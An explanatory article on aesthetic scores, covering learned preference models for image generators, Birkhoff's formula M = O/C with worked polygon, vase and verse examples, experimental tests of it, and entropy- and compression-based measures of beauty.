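# Computational measures of beauty and learned aesthetic scores

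## What is an aesthetic score, and what is it for?

An aesthetic score is a number that a formula or a trained computer model gives to an object, usually a picture, as an estimate of how good it looks. Psychologists and mathematicians have worked on such numbers since the nineteenth century. Today photo software uses them to pick the better shots, and people who build image generators use them to choose training pictures and adjust what the generators produce.

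THUDM's *ImageReward* is the public code page of a scoring model that researchers at Tsinghua University released in 2023. It includes four pictures that an image generator made from a single prompt, or text request, for a daytime painting of an ocean with clouds and birds. The model scores the pictures 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03.

The 0.58 comes from a preference model, which is a model trained on people's choices between images for the same prompt. Annotators look at two pictures side by side and pick one, and training adjusts the model until the picks tend to get the higher numbers. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, a later preference model, set out the usual link between scores and choices. If two pictures have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person picks the first is

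P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Among the ocean pictures, the best one should beat the runner-up about 58 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and the worst one about 93 percent of the time. A score of 0.58 on its own means little without the spread of the scores. THUDM describes that spread as roughly a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), which would put a picture with that score ahead of about 72 percent of the images the model scores.

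A preference model scores an image together with its prompt. Ma and colleagues had their annotators weigh looks, fit to the prompt and overall coherence together. The same painting of an ocean should therefore score lower if the prompt asked for a cat than if it asked for an ocean.

An aesthetic predictor is a model trained on human ratings to predict the rating an image would get, without considering the prompt. The best-known one is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. The raters behind it answered the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). If such a model gave the ocean picture a 6, it would be predicting that people like the original raters would rate the picture about 6 on average.

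An aesthetic measure is an explicit formula that computes a value from an object's properties, such as symmetry or how far a computer can compress the file, without using raters. The classic example is the American mathematician George Birkhoff's M = O/C, where O is order, meaning the regularities in an object, and C is complexity, meaning the effort of attending to its parts. Using the formula requires deciding what counts as a part. For polygons, Birkhoff counted the edges, according to Monoskop's *George David Birkhoff*. It is much less clear what to count in a painting of clouds, and two formulas that count different things will give the same painting different values.

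So one picture can have scores of 0.58, 6 and some third number from a formula without contradiction, because the scales are unrelated and so are the procedures behind them.

### What the number might stand for

A score of 6 for the ocean painting could describe how much people like it on average, how much one particular person likes it, or how much it merits being found beautiful. These can easily differ, and much of the confusion about aesthetic scores comes from switching between them.

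The most modest reading of an aesthetic score is that it is an average of people's ratings. *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, the documentation for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, describes the output this way, as "how much people like on average an image". Anyone can check such a claim by asking more people. But the average depends on which people are asked, and it hides disagreement among them. If half the raters give the painting a 9 and the other half a 3, the average is 6, a score that none of them gave.

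What one person likes is a different quantity, and we test it by showing that person the picture again a month later and checking whether the rating holds. People's ratings have a part in common, called shared taste, and a stable part that differs from person to person, called private taste. A model could in principle learn either. One trained on everybody's pooled ratings will mostly learn shared taste, and it will be wrong about any individual to the extent that private taste affects that person's ratings. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, object that image generators learn from a "one-size-fits-all measure of aesthetic appeal" when taste is personal and cultural.

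Merit is harder to define. Someone who calls a late Rembrandt self-portrait beautiful usually means more than "I like it" or "most people like it". They think that a visitor who shrugs and walks on has missed something. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Immanuel Kant both tried to explain how a judgement based on feeling could be one that other people ought to share. A survey cannot settle whether a picture has merit in this sense, because a whole public can be wrong about a painter, as Parisian critics of the 1870s are now widely thought to have been about the Impressionists. One would have to argue about the picture, or find judges whose eye one has reason to trust. Some philosophers deny that there is any fact about merit to be right or wrong about, and if they are correct, a score meant to measure it would have nothing to measure.

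Birkhoff's wording shows how unclear it can be what an aesthetic score measures. In a passage that Douchova (2015) quotes, he equates the aesthetic measure with "the feeling of value" that rewards the effort of looking. This could mean the feeling a typical viewer has, in which case the formula makes a psychological prediction that experiments could refute. But it could also mean the feeling an object deserves, and then a poor match with people's ratings need not count against the formula.

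Learned scores are also ambiguous, because they can be read as measuring either liking or quality. Schuhmann describes the collections of images that LAION selected with its predictor as having "high visual quality", but the raters had said only how much they liked each image. Treating liking as quality may be harmless when the job is to filter out blurry product photos, but it matters more when the pictures are paintings.

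### What people use the scores for

Aesthetic scores have many everyday uses. Hentschel (2022) lists choosing the most beautiful image from a set of photos, sorting a collection, and editing. In June 2024, Apple added an aesthetics score to Vision, the framework that app developers use for image analysis. Create with Swift's *Scoring the aesthetics of an image with the Vision framework* explains that this score runs from −1 to 1 and reflects qualities such as blur, exposure, colour balance, composition and subject matter. It is partly meant to separate memorable photos from "utility" ones. A photo of a receipt would be a utility photo even if it were sharp and well lit, so the score does not quite measure beauty. The sample code for Apple's *Generating thumbnails from videos* scores a video frame by frame to help choose the stills that will represent it.

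Birkhoff had more ambitious hopes. Science News quotes the journalist Marjorie Van de Water, who wrote that an architect could now test his creations "against an objective formula as well as against his own 'feeling.'" The architect would use the score during the design process, while he could still change the building to improve it. This is closer to what builders of image generators do now than to sorting finished holiday photos.

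Developers of image generators use scores at several points. Before training, a score can help decide which of the billions of pictures on the web a generator will learn from. During training, developers can adjust the generator to raise the scores of its pictures. Afterwards, a score can be used to pick the best of several outputs or hide the bad ones. For example, THUDM supplies an add-on for a popular image-making program that hides pictures from the gallery if they score below a limit set by the user. Researchers also compare generators by the average score of their pictures, but this can favor a generator that was trained using the same score.

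### A short history

Smith and Tinio, in *Introduction by the editors*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the psychology of aesthetics, date the field to the German psychologist Gustav Fechner's 1876 work on a Holbein Madonna and the golden section, the proportion of about 1.618 to 1. Fechner tested rectangles on people, expecting them to favour the one with that proportion, and *Fechner’s Aesthetics Revisited* credits him with the idea of using a metric to evaluate beauty. Birkhoff computed his numbers from the object rather than from viewers' responses. He presented a first version at a mathematical congress in Italy in 1928, spent a year travelling the world to study art, music and poetry, and published the book *Aesthetic Measure* in 1933. In the 1950s and 1960s, Max Bense in Stuttgart and Abraham Moles in France rebuilt the project on information theory, the mathematics of messages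 and their predictability that Claude Shannon had published in 1948, and called the result information aesthetics. Rul Gunzenhäuser's 1962 book, listed by Monoskop, grew out of a Stuttgart dissertation and covers both Birkhoff's theory and the newer one.

The field then returned to Fechner's approach, with far more viewers. From 2006, computer scientists trained models on photographs that members of photography websites had rated for one another. For Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a 2012 dataset, researchers collected about 255,000 photographs and their ratings from an online photo contest, as Taylor and colleagues recount. The aim then was to help people sort through too many pictures. After text-to-image generators arrived, researchers began using the scores to develop them. In 2022, LAION used its predictor to filter web images, and the first version of Stable Diffusion, an openly available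 generator, was trained on the result. ImageReward (2023) and HPSv3 (2025) are preference models that were also meant to improve the generators themselves.

### Some terms from machine learning and statistics

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind much of the recent work on aesthetic scores. To train one, engineers add a known amount of random noise, like the static on an old television, to a picture and have a neural network estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. They repeat this with a huge number of pictures, at every level of noise from faint to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure static and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often over a few dozen steps, with the user's prompt guiding each step. The pictures a model makes depend heavily on the pictures it was trained on.

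Fine-tuning means training a model further after its main training, on a smaller set of examples or towards a new goal. It adjusts the model's existing weights, which are the numbers inside the network, so it takes far less computation than training from scratch. One can fine-tune a generator on a few thousand attractive photographs, or train it directly to produce images that score higher. THUDM offers a method of the second kind for Stable Diffusion, using ImageReward as the score.

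A reward is a score that training or search tries to raise. The ocean painting's 0.58 is a description when someone only reads it, and becomes a reward once a program starts changing things to get 0.68. Fine-tuning against a score changes the generator, while search leaves the generator unchanged, makes many pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. Ma and colleagues use HPSv3 in roughly this way to refine images over several rounds. The Decoder's *ImageReward improves Stable Diffusion with human feedback* traces the pairing of a generator with a separate scorer to OpenAI's first DALL-E, where one model produced the images and another, CLIP, evaluated how closely they matched the text.

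CLIP also supplies the input for several aesthetic scores. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. The list for an image is called its CLIP embedding, and it has 768 entries in the version LAION used. Pictures with similar content have similar embeddings, though no single entry means "ocean" or "birds". The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor uses only the embedding, not the pixels, so anything the embedding leaves out cannot affect the score.

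To find out whether a score matches human judgement, researchers usually report a correlation coefficient. This is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of values rise and fall together, with 0 for no linear relation at all. For people's ratings x and a model's scores y, the common version (Pearson's) is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Suppose people rate four pictures 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a model gives them 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. Then r is 0.99, even though the model's scores are bunched in the middle of the scale, because the coefficient ignores units and spread. Now swap the model's last two scores, so that the third picture gets the 6 and the fourth the 5.5. The correlation drops to 0.74. Spearman's version, which uses only the rank order, gives 0.8. Many researchers would be content with either figure. Yet anybody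 who used this model to choose the single best picture would choose the wrong one. A correlation describes the whole set, while a program that hunts for the highest score cares only about the top end.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a call centre may find that its best staff handle the most calls per hour and start paying everyone by that number. Staff may then hurry customers off the line with their problems unsolved. Calls per hour was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the managers cared about, which was solved problems. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

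## How does Birkhoff's formula work, and does it match what people like?

Birkhoff's formula, M = O/C, began with music. Almost thirty years before his book came out, he noticed while listening to classical pieces how much his pleasure depended on the pattern of the tones. *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) describes how he later extended the idea to tiles, vases and poems.

Birkhoff divided aesthetic experience into three stages. The first is an effort of attention, which grows with the complexity of the object. The second is a feeling of value that rewards the effort. In the third, the person realises that the object has some order, such as a symmetry, which may be partly hidden. M measures order per unit of effort, so an object that takes twice the effort needs twice the order to reach the same M.

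Birkhoff took C to be the number of units that each need a conscious act of attention, such as the notes of a melody. For O he added up the associations that an object's form sets off, counting pleasant ones, such as repetition and balance, as positive and unpleasant ones, such as dissonance or a lack of clarity, as negative. He left out what he called connotative associations, which come from an object's meaning or purpose, because he thought the formula could only handle form. Garabedian (1934), in *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure*, a review for mathematicians, quotes him on the "transcendent importance" of these associations in creative art.

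The argument from effort is older than Birkhoff. *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons*, an essay on eighteenth-century British aesthetics, quotes a version by the philosopher Alexander Gerard. He thought that uniform objects enter the mind easily but soon stop giving pleasure, while boundless variety would leave the mind "fatigued and pained". So for Gerard, an object can be too simple or too complicated. Birkhoff's ratio penalizes only complexity, so if two objects have equal order, the simpler one always gets the higher M.

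### Scoring a polygon

Polygons were the first objects that Birkhoff scored in detail. He kept to flat shapes of similar size that could serve as tiles, and he ignored colour and material to keep connotations out. For these shapes the formula becomes

M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C.

Douchová sets out the rules for each term:

- V is 1 if the left half of the shape mirrors the right half, and 0 otherwise. A match between top and bottom earns nothing.
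- E, for equilibrium, is 1 if the shape looks securely balanced, 0 if the balance looks doubtful and −1 if the shape looks ready to topple. Any shape with V = 1 automatically gets E = 1.
- R rewards rotational symmetry. Let q be the number of equal turns that bring the shape back to where it started, with the shape looking the same after each one. For most shapes that also have mirror symmetry, R is q/2, up to a maximum of 3. Other shapes with rotational symmetry get 1 if q is even and 0 if it is odd.
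- HV is 2 if every edge runs along a horizontal or vertical line, as in a rectangle or the letter H. It is 1 for some looser fits to a grid, such as a diamond standing on its point, and 0 otherwise.
- F is a penalty for unsatisfactory form. Birkhoff listed seven conditions, among them that no angle should be under 20 degrees, that corners should not crowd together and that the shape should have some symmetry. Breaking one condition costs 1 point, and breaking several costs 2.
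- C is the number of straight lines that contain the edges. A six-pointed star has twelve edges, but they lie on only six lines, so its C is 6.

Take a square resting on one side. It has mirror symmetry, so V = 1 and E = 1. Four quarter turns bring it back to the start, which makes R = 4/2 = 2. All its edges are horizontal or vertical, so HV = 2. It breaks none of the conditions, so F = 0, and its edges lie on four lines. Therefore

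M = (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 0) / 4 = 1.5.

A rectangle that is not a square differs only in R. It looks the same after a half turn but not after a quarter turn, so q = 2 and R = 1:

M = (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 0) / 4 = 1.25.

An equilateral triangle resting on its base has q = 3 and therefore R = 1.5. Its slanted sides do not fit the grid, so HV = 0, but it needs only three lines:

M = (1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0 − 0) / 3 = 7/6, or about 1.17.

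All three results match the values Douchová gives from the book in which Birkhoff scored 90 polygons. A lopsided triangle can score as low as −1.

No polygon scores higher than the square. The largest possible values of V, E, R and HV are 1, 1, 3 and 2, so O cannot exceed 7. A shape with five or more lines therefore cannot score above 7/5 = 1.4, and no triangle scores above 7/6. That leaves the four-line shapes, of which the square scores highest. Birkhoff stated this result as a "theorem", but he warned that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far". He did not always follow the ranking in practice. According to Science News, he advised against a square cinema screen because a frame should be neutral and an obvious ratio such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1 might distract from the picture.

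The same ceiling of 7 limits complicated shapes more severely. A polygon with twenty lines cannot score above 0.35, however well its parts fit together. Two centuries earlier, the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who also worked with uniformity and variety, thought that regular polygons became more beautiful as they gained sides, at least until there were too many for the eye to take in. He would have put a regular hexagon above a square, but Birkhoff's formula cannot give a hexagon more than 7/6.

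A rectangle's proportions barely affect M. M is 1.25 both for a rectangle with Fechner's golden proportion and for one twice as long as it is wide. This may be only a minor defect. *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited* describes a very mixed record of attempts to repeat Fechner's finding that people prefer the golden proportion, and recent reviews suggest that his method produced the result. Psychologists later tested 79 people on rectangles and found that individuals had strong preferences, but these varied from person to person, and the group as a whole had only weak preferences.

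### Vases, melodies and verse

For other kinds of object, Birkhoff kept the ratio but changed what he counted. With vases, he looked only at the outline and ignored handles and spouts. C is the number of noticeable points on the outline: its ends, corners, widest and narrowest places, and the places where it switches from bulging outwards to curving inwards. O is mainly the number of independent 1:1 and 1:2 ratios among the widths and heights that these points mark off. A vase with five such points on each side has C = 10. If its measurements contain five such ratios, M = 5/10 = 0.5. Birkhoff scored eight vases this way, and a Ming jar came first with 0.80, according to Futility Closet's *Graceful Figures* (2011).

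For a melody, C is the number of notes, and the terms of O reward patterns among them. Birkhoff found that no good melody had a low M and no poor one a high M. Garabedian objected that the formula merely restated textbook rules that theorists had already drawn from the great composers. He also objected that it left out rests, which are important in the first movement of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony.

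For verse, Science News gives the order term as

O = aa + 2r + 2m − 2ae − 2ce,

where aa counts alliteration and assonance (repeated consonant and vowel sounds), r rhymes and m musical sounds. The last two terms subtract points for too much alliteration and too many consonants. A stanza of Tennyson's "Come into the garden, Maud" scores 0.77. Birkhoff also wrote a six-line poem on his own principles, which scored 0.62. The opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" beats both with 0.83.

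Birkhoff's scores can't be compared across different kinds of object, so the Ming jar's score, slightly above the Tennyson's and slightly below the Coleridge's, doesn't rank its beauty against theirs. C counts points on the jar's outline but sounds in a poem, and there is no way to convert one into the other. The weights in O also differ from one kind of object to another. The chord sequences Garabedian mentions, with M = 15 and M = 16, score about ten times as high as the square only because Birkhoff counted different things in each case. Birkhoff himself called for definitions of O and C "within each class of aesthetic objects", and he kept the classes narrow, so M might help a potter choose between two vases but not between a vase and a tile.

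### Testing the formula on people

Psychologists began testing the formula within a few years of the book. R. C. Davis published a test in 1936, John Beebe-Center and Carroll Pratt in 1937, and D. J. Wilson in 1939. These early studies usually asked volunteers which objects they preferred and checked whether M, the formula's score, correlated with their answers. Douchová reports that the results were usually negative and that none of the studies she reviews supported the measure.

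In 1941, Hans Eysenck, a psychologist working in Britain, also found low correlations between M and people's beauty ratings, as Nadal, Munar and colleagues (2010) recount in *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation*. He then collected responses to many geometrical figures and looked for features that predicted those responses. Features related to order and complexity were useful, but they did not combine as Birkhoff had proposed. In a simplified version of his own formula the following year, both order and complexity increased beauty.

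The simplest formula with that property is a product, M = O × C, and writers often credit it to Eysenck. Douchová credits the same product to Moles, one of the founders of information aesthetics. The change from division to multiplication matters a great deal, even with Birkhoff's own counts:

| Shape | O | C | O/C | O × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Rectangle | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 20 |
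| Equilateral triangle | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 | 10.5 |
| Six-pointed star | 6 | 6 | 1 | 36 |

The star moves from last place to first. Both formulas reward symmetry, so an experiment that used only shapes of similar complexity could hardly distinguish between them. A better test would use shapes that are equally orderly but differ in complexity.

Harold McWhinnie, who reviewed the research in 1968, defended Birkhoff by arguing that the psychologists had measured which objects people preferred, while Birkhoff was concerned with judgements about the object itself. But Birkhoff tested M against his own sense of which objects were beautiful, so it is hard to see why other people's responses should not count. Asking people with a trained eye instead of ordinary viewers seems to weaken the case for the formula further. Douchová notes that in experiments artists tend to like less predictable objects and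 take less interest in very regular ones.

An online experiment published in 2023 tested the vase formula. The researchers drew 25 simple vases by combining five widths with five degrees of curvature in the outline. Sixty people, mostly university students, rated how much they liked each vase. The average ratings ranged from 15 to 71 on a 100-point scale. Their correlation with M was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few vases.

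One problem was that M took only two different values across all 25 vases. It gives full credit for a ratio of exactly 1:2 and none for a near miss, so most changes of shape don't affect it. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people like order in general, though it does show how coarse the vase formula is. In 1999, Tomáš Staudek had already proposed a version that gives partial credit to ratios close to the ideal. With his version the correlation rose to 0.48, which accounts for 23 percent of the variation in the average ratings.

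A statistical model that used only width and curvature, and let the effect of each depend on the other, accounted for 96 percent. That figure is inflated because the researchers fitted eight coefficients and a constant to 25 averages and tested the model on the same vases. Still, the gap is large, and the ratings followed a smooth pattern that a count of special ratios would miss. People liked medium widths and medium curves best. The ratio they preferred between a vase's narrowest and widest parts varied from 0.34 to 0.47 depending on the vase's width, below Birkhoff's ideal of 0.5.

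Birkhoff's practical advice matched people's ratings better. He wrote that a vase's neck should be at least one-eighth as wide as the vase is tall, but he left this rule out of M. The four vases with the narrowest necks broke the rule and received the lowest ratings. The worst of them had a neck so thin that it looked fragile and could barely have held more than one flower. So usefulness, which Birkhoff had excluded from his theory, seems to have affected how much people liked a bare outline on a screen.

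### Does complexity put people off?

Birkhoff's ratio implies that, for a given amount of order, people should like an object less as it gets more complex. Friedenberg and Bertamini (2015), in *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape*, found the reverse with eight-sided shapes. In their first experiment, the shapes had roughly the same area but outlines of different lengths, so some were compact and others sprawling. People rated shapes with longer outlines as more attractive, and also favoured partial symmetry. In the second experiment, the outlines were all the same length, and people found shapes with more dents more attractive.

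These results are only indirect evidence against the formula, because Birkhoff's C counts lines, and an eight-sided shape usually has about eight of them whether it is compact or sprawling. But the sprawling shapes are unlikely to have taken less effort to look at, so the findings count against his claim that effort lowers the reward. The liking for partial symmetry, however, fits his account of order.

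The best-known alternative to both the ratio and the product is a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, proposed in 1874 that a sensation becomes more pleasant as it gets stronger, up to a point, and then turns unpleasant, as when warm water gets too hot. In 1971 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne applied the idea to complexity. He thought complexity stimulates two systems in the brain, one for reward and one for aversion. The reward system responds first, so a little complexity is more pleasant than none. The aversion system takes more complexity to activate but eventually outweighs the reward system. People should therefore like moderately complex things best, much as Gerard had supposed.

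If Berlyne is right, researchers could get almost any result by their choice of shapes. People would seem to like complexity if the shapes were fairly plain and dislike it if they were very intricate. This makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the experiment covered only one side of the curve.

*Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited* tried to avoid this problem by showing people the whole range at once. The researchers made each object by distorting a virtual sphere, from 2 times for the simplest object to 31 times for the most complex. They measured complexity by how much the distance from the centre varied over the surface. By this measure, a sphere has no complexity, a potato has some and a bell pepper has more. Each of 200 people saw a sheet with ten of these objects and picked the most attractive.

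Participants most often chose the two most complex objects, followed by the simplest one. They chose objects of medium complexity least often, the opposite of what Berlyne predicted. The researchers also calculated a version of Birkhoff's M for the objects, using a measure of symmetry as O. It explained why people liked the simplest object but not why they liked the most complex ones. The researchers doubted that even more complex objects would have been less popular, since few natural objects are more complex than the most complex ones they tested. Several participants said the objects looked like hearts, faces or rocks. Such resemblances may have influenced their choices, and neither theory takes them into account.

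Nadal and colleagues suspected that researchers kept getting different results because they meant different things by complexity. They asked 94 students without art training to rate the beauty of 120 pictures from 1 to 5. The pictures had three levels of complexity and included abstract and representational art as well as ordinary photographs and illustrations. Complexity made a clear difference only for representational pictures that were not art, where the average rating rose from 2.11 for simple pictures to 3.55 for complex ones. Even there, the students may have been responding to the subject rather than the complexity, because the simple pictures tended to show single objects, such as bananas or a pencil, and most of the complex ones showed natural scenery.

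The same students then rated half of the pictures on seven features, and the ratings fell into three groups: the number and variety of elements, the difficulty of organising them into a coherent scene, and asymmetry. Beauty ratings rose with the number and variety of elements and were highest for the best-organised pictures. There was a hint of a peak at intermediate asymmetry, but it was not statistically significant. Nadal and colleagues called this part of their work exploratory because they had not chosen the pictures to vary on one feature at a time.

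They then checked whether the same pattern appeared in 15 earlier results, grouped by the kind of complexity that the experimenters had varied:

| Liking as complexity increased | Number and variety of elements | Disorganisation | Asymmetry, alone or with number of elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fell, or was lowest in the middle | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Was highest in the middle | 1 | 0 | 3 |

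Fifteen results are not many, and some experiments in this literature used as few as eight people per condition or only five pictures. But the pattern helps explain the disagreement. People seem to like having more to look at, but dislike struggling to make sense of it. Birkhoff's C is closest to the number of elements, and his O is closest to how well they fit together. Read this way, the evidence supports his view of order and Eysenck's view of complexity. In three of the four experiments in the asymmetry column, people preferred an intermediate level. This suggests refining V, which always gives perfect mirror symmetry full marks.

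### Objections to the formula

Birkhoff chose his weights by introspection. The theory of attention doesn't explain why a rhyme should count twice as much as an alliteration, or why the penalty for sharp angles should begin at 20 degrees. Some features also count more than their individual weights suggest. Mirror symmetry earns 1 point for V and automatically another for E, and it can also raise R. If Birkhoff adjusted the rules until the scores matched his own taste, that match is only weak evidence for the formula.

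A defender can reply that every scientific formula starts with a guess, and that Birkhoff made his explicit, so anyone who dislikes a weight can change it or estimate a better one from people's ratings. Eysenck's work shows that this approach can be useful. But a formula with weights set by ratings describes the taste of the people who gave them, which abandons much of Birkhoff's ambition to measure beauty from the object alone.

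Another objection is that O and C are not independent. The six-pointed star has a C of 6 because it is so regular that its twelve edges lie on only six lines. Its regularity therefore both raises O and lowers C. If C counted edges instead, the star's M would fall from 1 to 0.5. A low C can also limit O, since a triangle has too few sides to earn the full 3 points for R.

Order and complexity need not overlap if one defines them carefully. *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons* points out that uniformity and variety are opposites only when they concern the same property. A rectangle has equal angles and unequal sides, while a rhombus has equal sides and unequal angles, so each is uniform in one property and varied in another. A better formula could measure order in one set of properties and complexity in another. This would save Birkhoff's general idea but change his polygon scores.

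Critics also complain that the ratio gives complex objects lower scores, and that it measures how efficiently an object pleases rather than how much. Birkhoff could accept the second point, since he described M as a reward for effort. He could answer the first by saying that complex objects have more room for order. This is a reasonable defence in music, because a longer piece can contain more repetitions and harmonies, so O can grow along with C. It fails for polygons, where O cannot exceed 7 however many lines a shape has. Efficiency is also a strange thing to want from art, since a limerick may well give more pleasure per word than *Middlemarch*, but few readers would call it the more beautiful work.

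## What did information theory add to the formulas?

Birkhoff had to decide by hand what counted as a part and how many points to give each kind of order, and he needed new rules for every class of object. Information theory seemed to make these decisions unnecessary. Claude Shannon had shown how to measure any message in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A digital picture is a message made of pixels, so one formula could in principle apply to a vase, a Mondrian and a holiday photo.

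### Entropy and description length

Shannon called his measure entropy. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

The simplest way to apply this to a picture is to count how often each colour occurs and treat the frequencies as probabilities. Take three images of 8 by 8 pixels, each with 32 black pixels and 32 white ones. In one, the left half is black and the right half white. Another is a checkerboard, and in the last the black pixels lie scattered at random. Half the pixels are black in every case, so all three images have

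H = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit per pixel.

The formula uses only the proportions of the colours, so shuffling a picture's pixels leaves H unchanged. Javaheri Javid, Blackwell and colleagues give a similar example with three shades of grey in *Correlation Between Human Aesthetic Judgement and Spatial Complexity Measure*. A symmetrical pattern, a partly structured one and a random one all have an entropy of 1.58 bits.

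Kolmogorov complexity does depend on the arrangement. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, one of three people who arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. "Left half black" fully describes the first image, and "alternate black and white" almost fully describes the second. The random dots have no such short description. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to place 32 black pixels on 64 squares, so it takes about 61 bits to single out one of them. A few of these arrangements have short descriptions, but most do not, because there are too few short descriptions for them all. Descriptions under 50 bits could cover fewer than one arrangement in 1,600.

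With images this small, the choice of programming language matters more than the pattern. In most languages even the checkerboard program would take more than 64 bits, so listing the pixels would be shorter. The difference between the patterns is clear at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, where the checkerboard program is barely longer but the random dots need about a million bits.

A more serious difficulty is that no procedure can find the shortest program for every object. Researchers instead compress the picture file and use its compressed size as an estimate, which can be too high but not too low. The size of the error depends on the compressor. *Automatic analysis of artistic paintings using information-based measures* (Silva, Pratas and colleagues, 2021) compared seven compression programs on 4,266 paintings. The best one improved on the runner-up by about 26 percent but took about 270 hours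 to process the collection. Even a good compressor can miss a pattern entirely. If the dots of a large picture followed the binary digits of π, a short program could draw it, but ordinary compression software would treat it as noise.

Another way to make entropy sensitive to arrangement, which takes less computation, is to measure how uncertain a pixel's colour remains once its neighbour is known. On the checkerboard this uncertainty is 0, because the next pixel always has the other colour. In the half-and-half image it is 0 going down and about 0.46 bits going across, because the only uncertainty is where the black ends. In the random dots it is close to 1. Javaheri Javid and colleagues averaged this quantity over eight directions for their grey patterns and got 1.39 for the symmetrical one, 1.41 for the partly structured one and 1.58 for the random one. The method therefore identifies randomness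 quite well but barely distinguishes a symmetrical pattern from a partly structured one.

They then compared the measure with beauty judgements that 55 psychology students in Leipzig had made for an earlier study. For six asymmetrical black-and-white patterns, the measure produced exactly the students' ranking, with a correlation of 0.93. For six symmetrical patterns, the correlation was −0.03. Javaheri Javid and colleagues suspect that the symmetrical patterns were too mixed, since some had one axis of symmetry and others two or four. With so few patterns, either result might change with another six. But the poor result for symmetrical patterns is not surprising, because a measure that compares only adjacent pixels cannot detect whether the left side of a picture mirrors the right.

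Khalili (2017), in *On the mathematics of beauty*, tries another fix. The measure is the sum of three entropies: that of the image, that of the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and that of the changes in those changes. Among patterns with the same overall brightness, the more appealing ones tended to have a higher total. However, Khalili decided which patterns in the main set were more appealing, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else's taste.

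### Order and complexity in bits

Max Bense wanted to put Birkhoff's ratio on this new footing. He assumed that objects carry an "aesthetic state" that does not depend on who is looking, and that one can measure it from their order and complexity. In the informational version of Birkhoff's formula, entropy stands for complexity and redundancy stands for order. Redundancy is the amount by which a message falls short of the greatest entropy it could have. In English, for example, the letter u after a q is nearly always redundant. One simple ratio of this kind is

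M = (H_max − H) / H_max.

With two colours, H_max is 1 bit. All three of the 8 by 8 images therefore score 0, although two of them are perfectly regular. An image with 58 black pixels scores 0.55 wherever its six white pixels are, and an entirely black image gets the top score of 1.

Abraham Moles was more interested in the tension between the two quantities. A message with no redundancy is unintelligible and a wholly redundant one is banal, so a work of art has to fall somewhere in between. Composers took up the same idea. In 1959 the computer music pioneers Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson wrote of "fluctuations between the two extremes of total randomness and total redundancy" (quoted in Patteson, 2024, *Entropy, melody, beauty*). This resembles Berlyne's upside-down U and has the same weakness. Almost all music lies between those extremes, and the theory doesn't specify which point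 between them is best.

Experiments had suggested that conscious working memory can take in no more than about 16 bits of visual information per second, and Herbert Franke, a physicist and computer artist, concluded that artists should supply information at about that rate. Tomáš Staudek, who later refined Birkhoff's vase formula, allowed eight seconds for taking in a whole work, which gives a limit of 128 bits. Counted in pixels, the random 8 by 8 image is within the limit at 64 bits, but a random 12 by 12 image exceeds it at 144 bits, and so does practically any photograph. However, viewers do not look at photographs one pixel at a time. One could count faces, trees or brushstrokes instead, but someone would have to choose those units, and information theory was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

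The psychologist Rudolf Arnheim thought that the information-theoretic approach confused order with disorder. Tabacchi and Termini (2015), in *Birkhoff's aesthetics, Arnheim's entropy*, quote his argument. He says that information theorists treat information as the opposite of entropy, and therefore as a kind of order. But they also hold that less probable messages carry more information, which makes a completely disordered message the most informative. It would follow that the greatest disorder conveys the greatest order, which Arnheim called a "Babylonian muddle".

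Some of the confusion is only verbal, because Shannon's information measures how much a message narrows down the possibilities, and this need not be called order. Arnheim's better point is that structures can have different levels of order. He placed a blank sheet at the lowest level, although it is perfectly orderly, because it contains so little to organise. A Bach fugue may be less uniform and yet have a much higher level of order. He also thought that order was necessary but not sufficient for aesthetic excellence, so even a perfect measure of order would not fully capture that excellence.

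Rigau, Feixas and Sbert (2007), in *Conceptualizing Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure Using Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proposed a ratio that takes arrangement into account. They picture the artist as starting with a palette. If the picture has N pixels and the colours have entropy H, then placing colours independently would leave N × H bits of uncertainty. The finished picture needs only K bits, its Kolmogorov complexity. Order is the reduction from one to the other, and

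M = (N × H − K) / (N × H).

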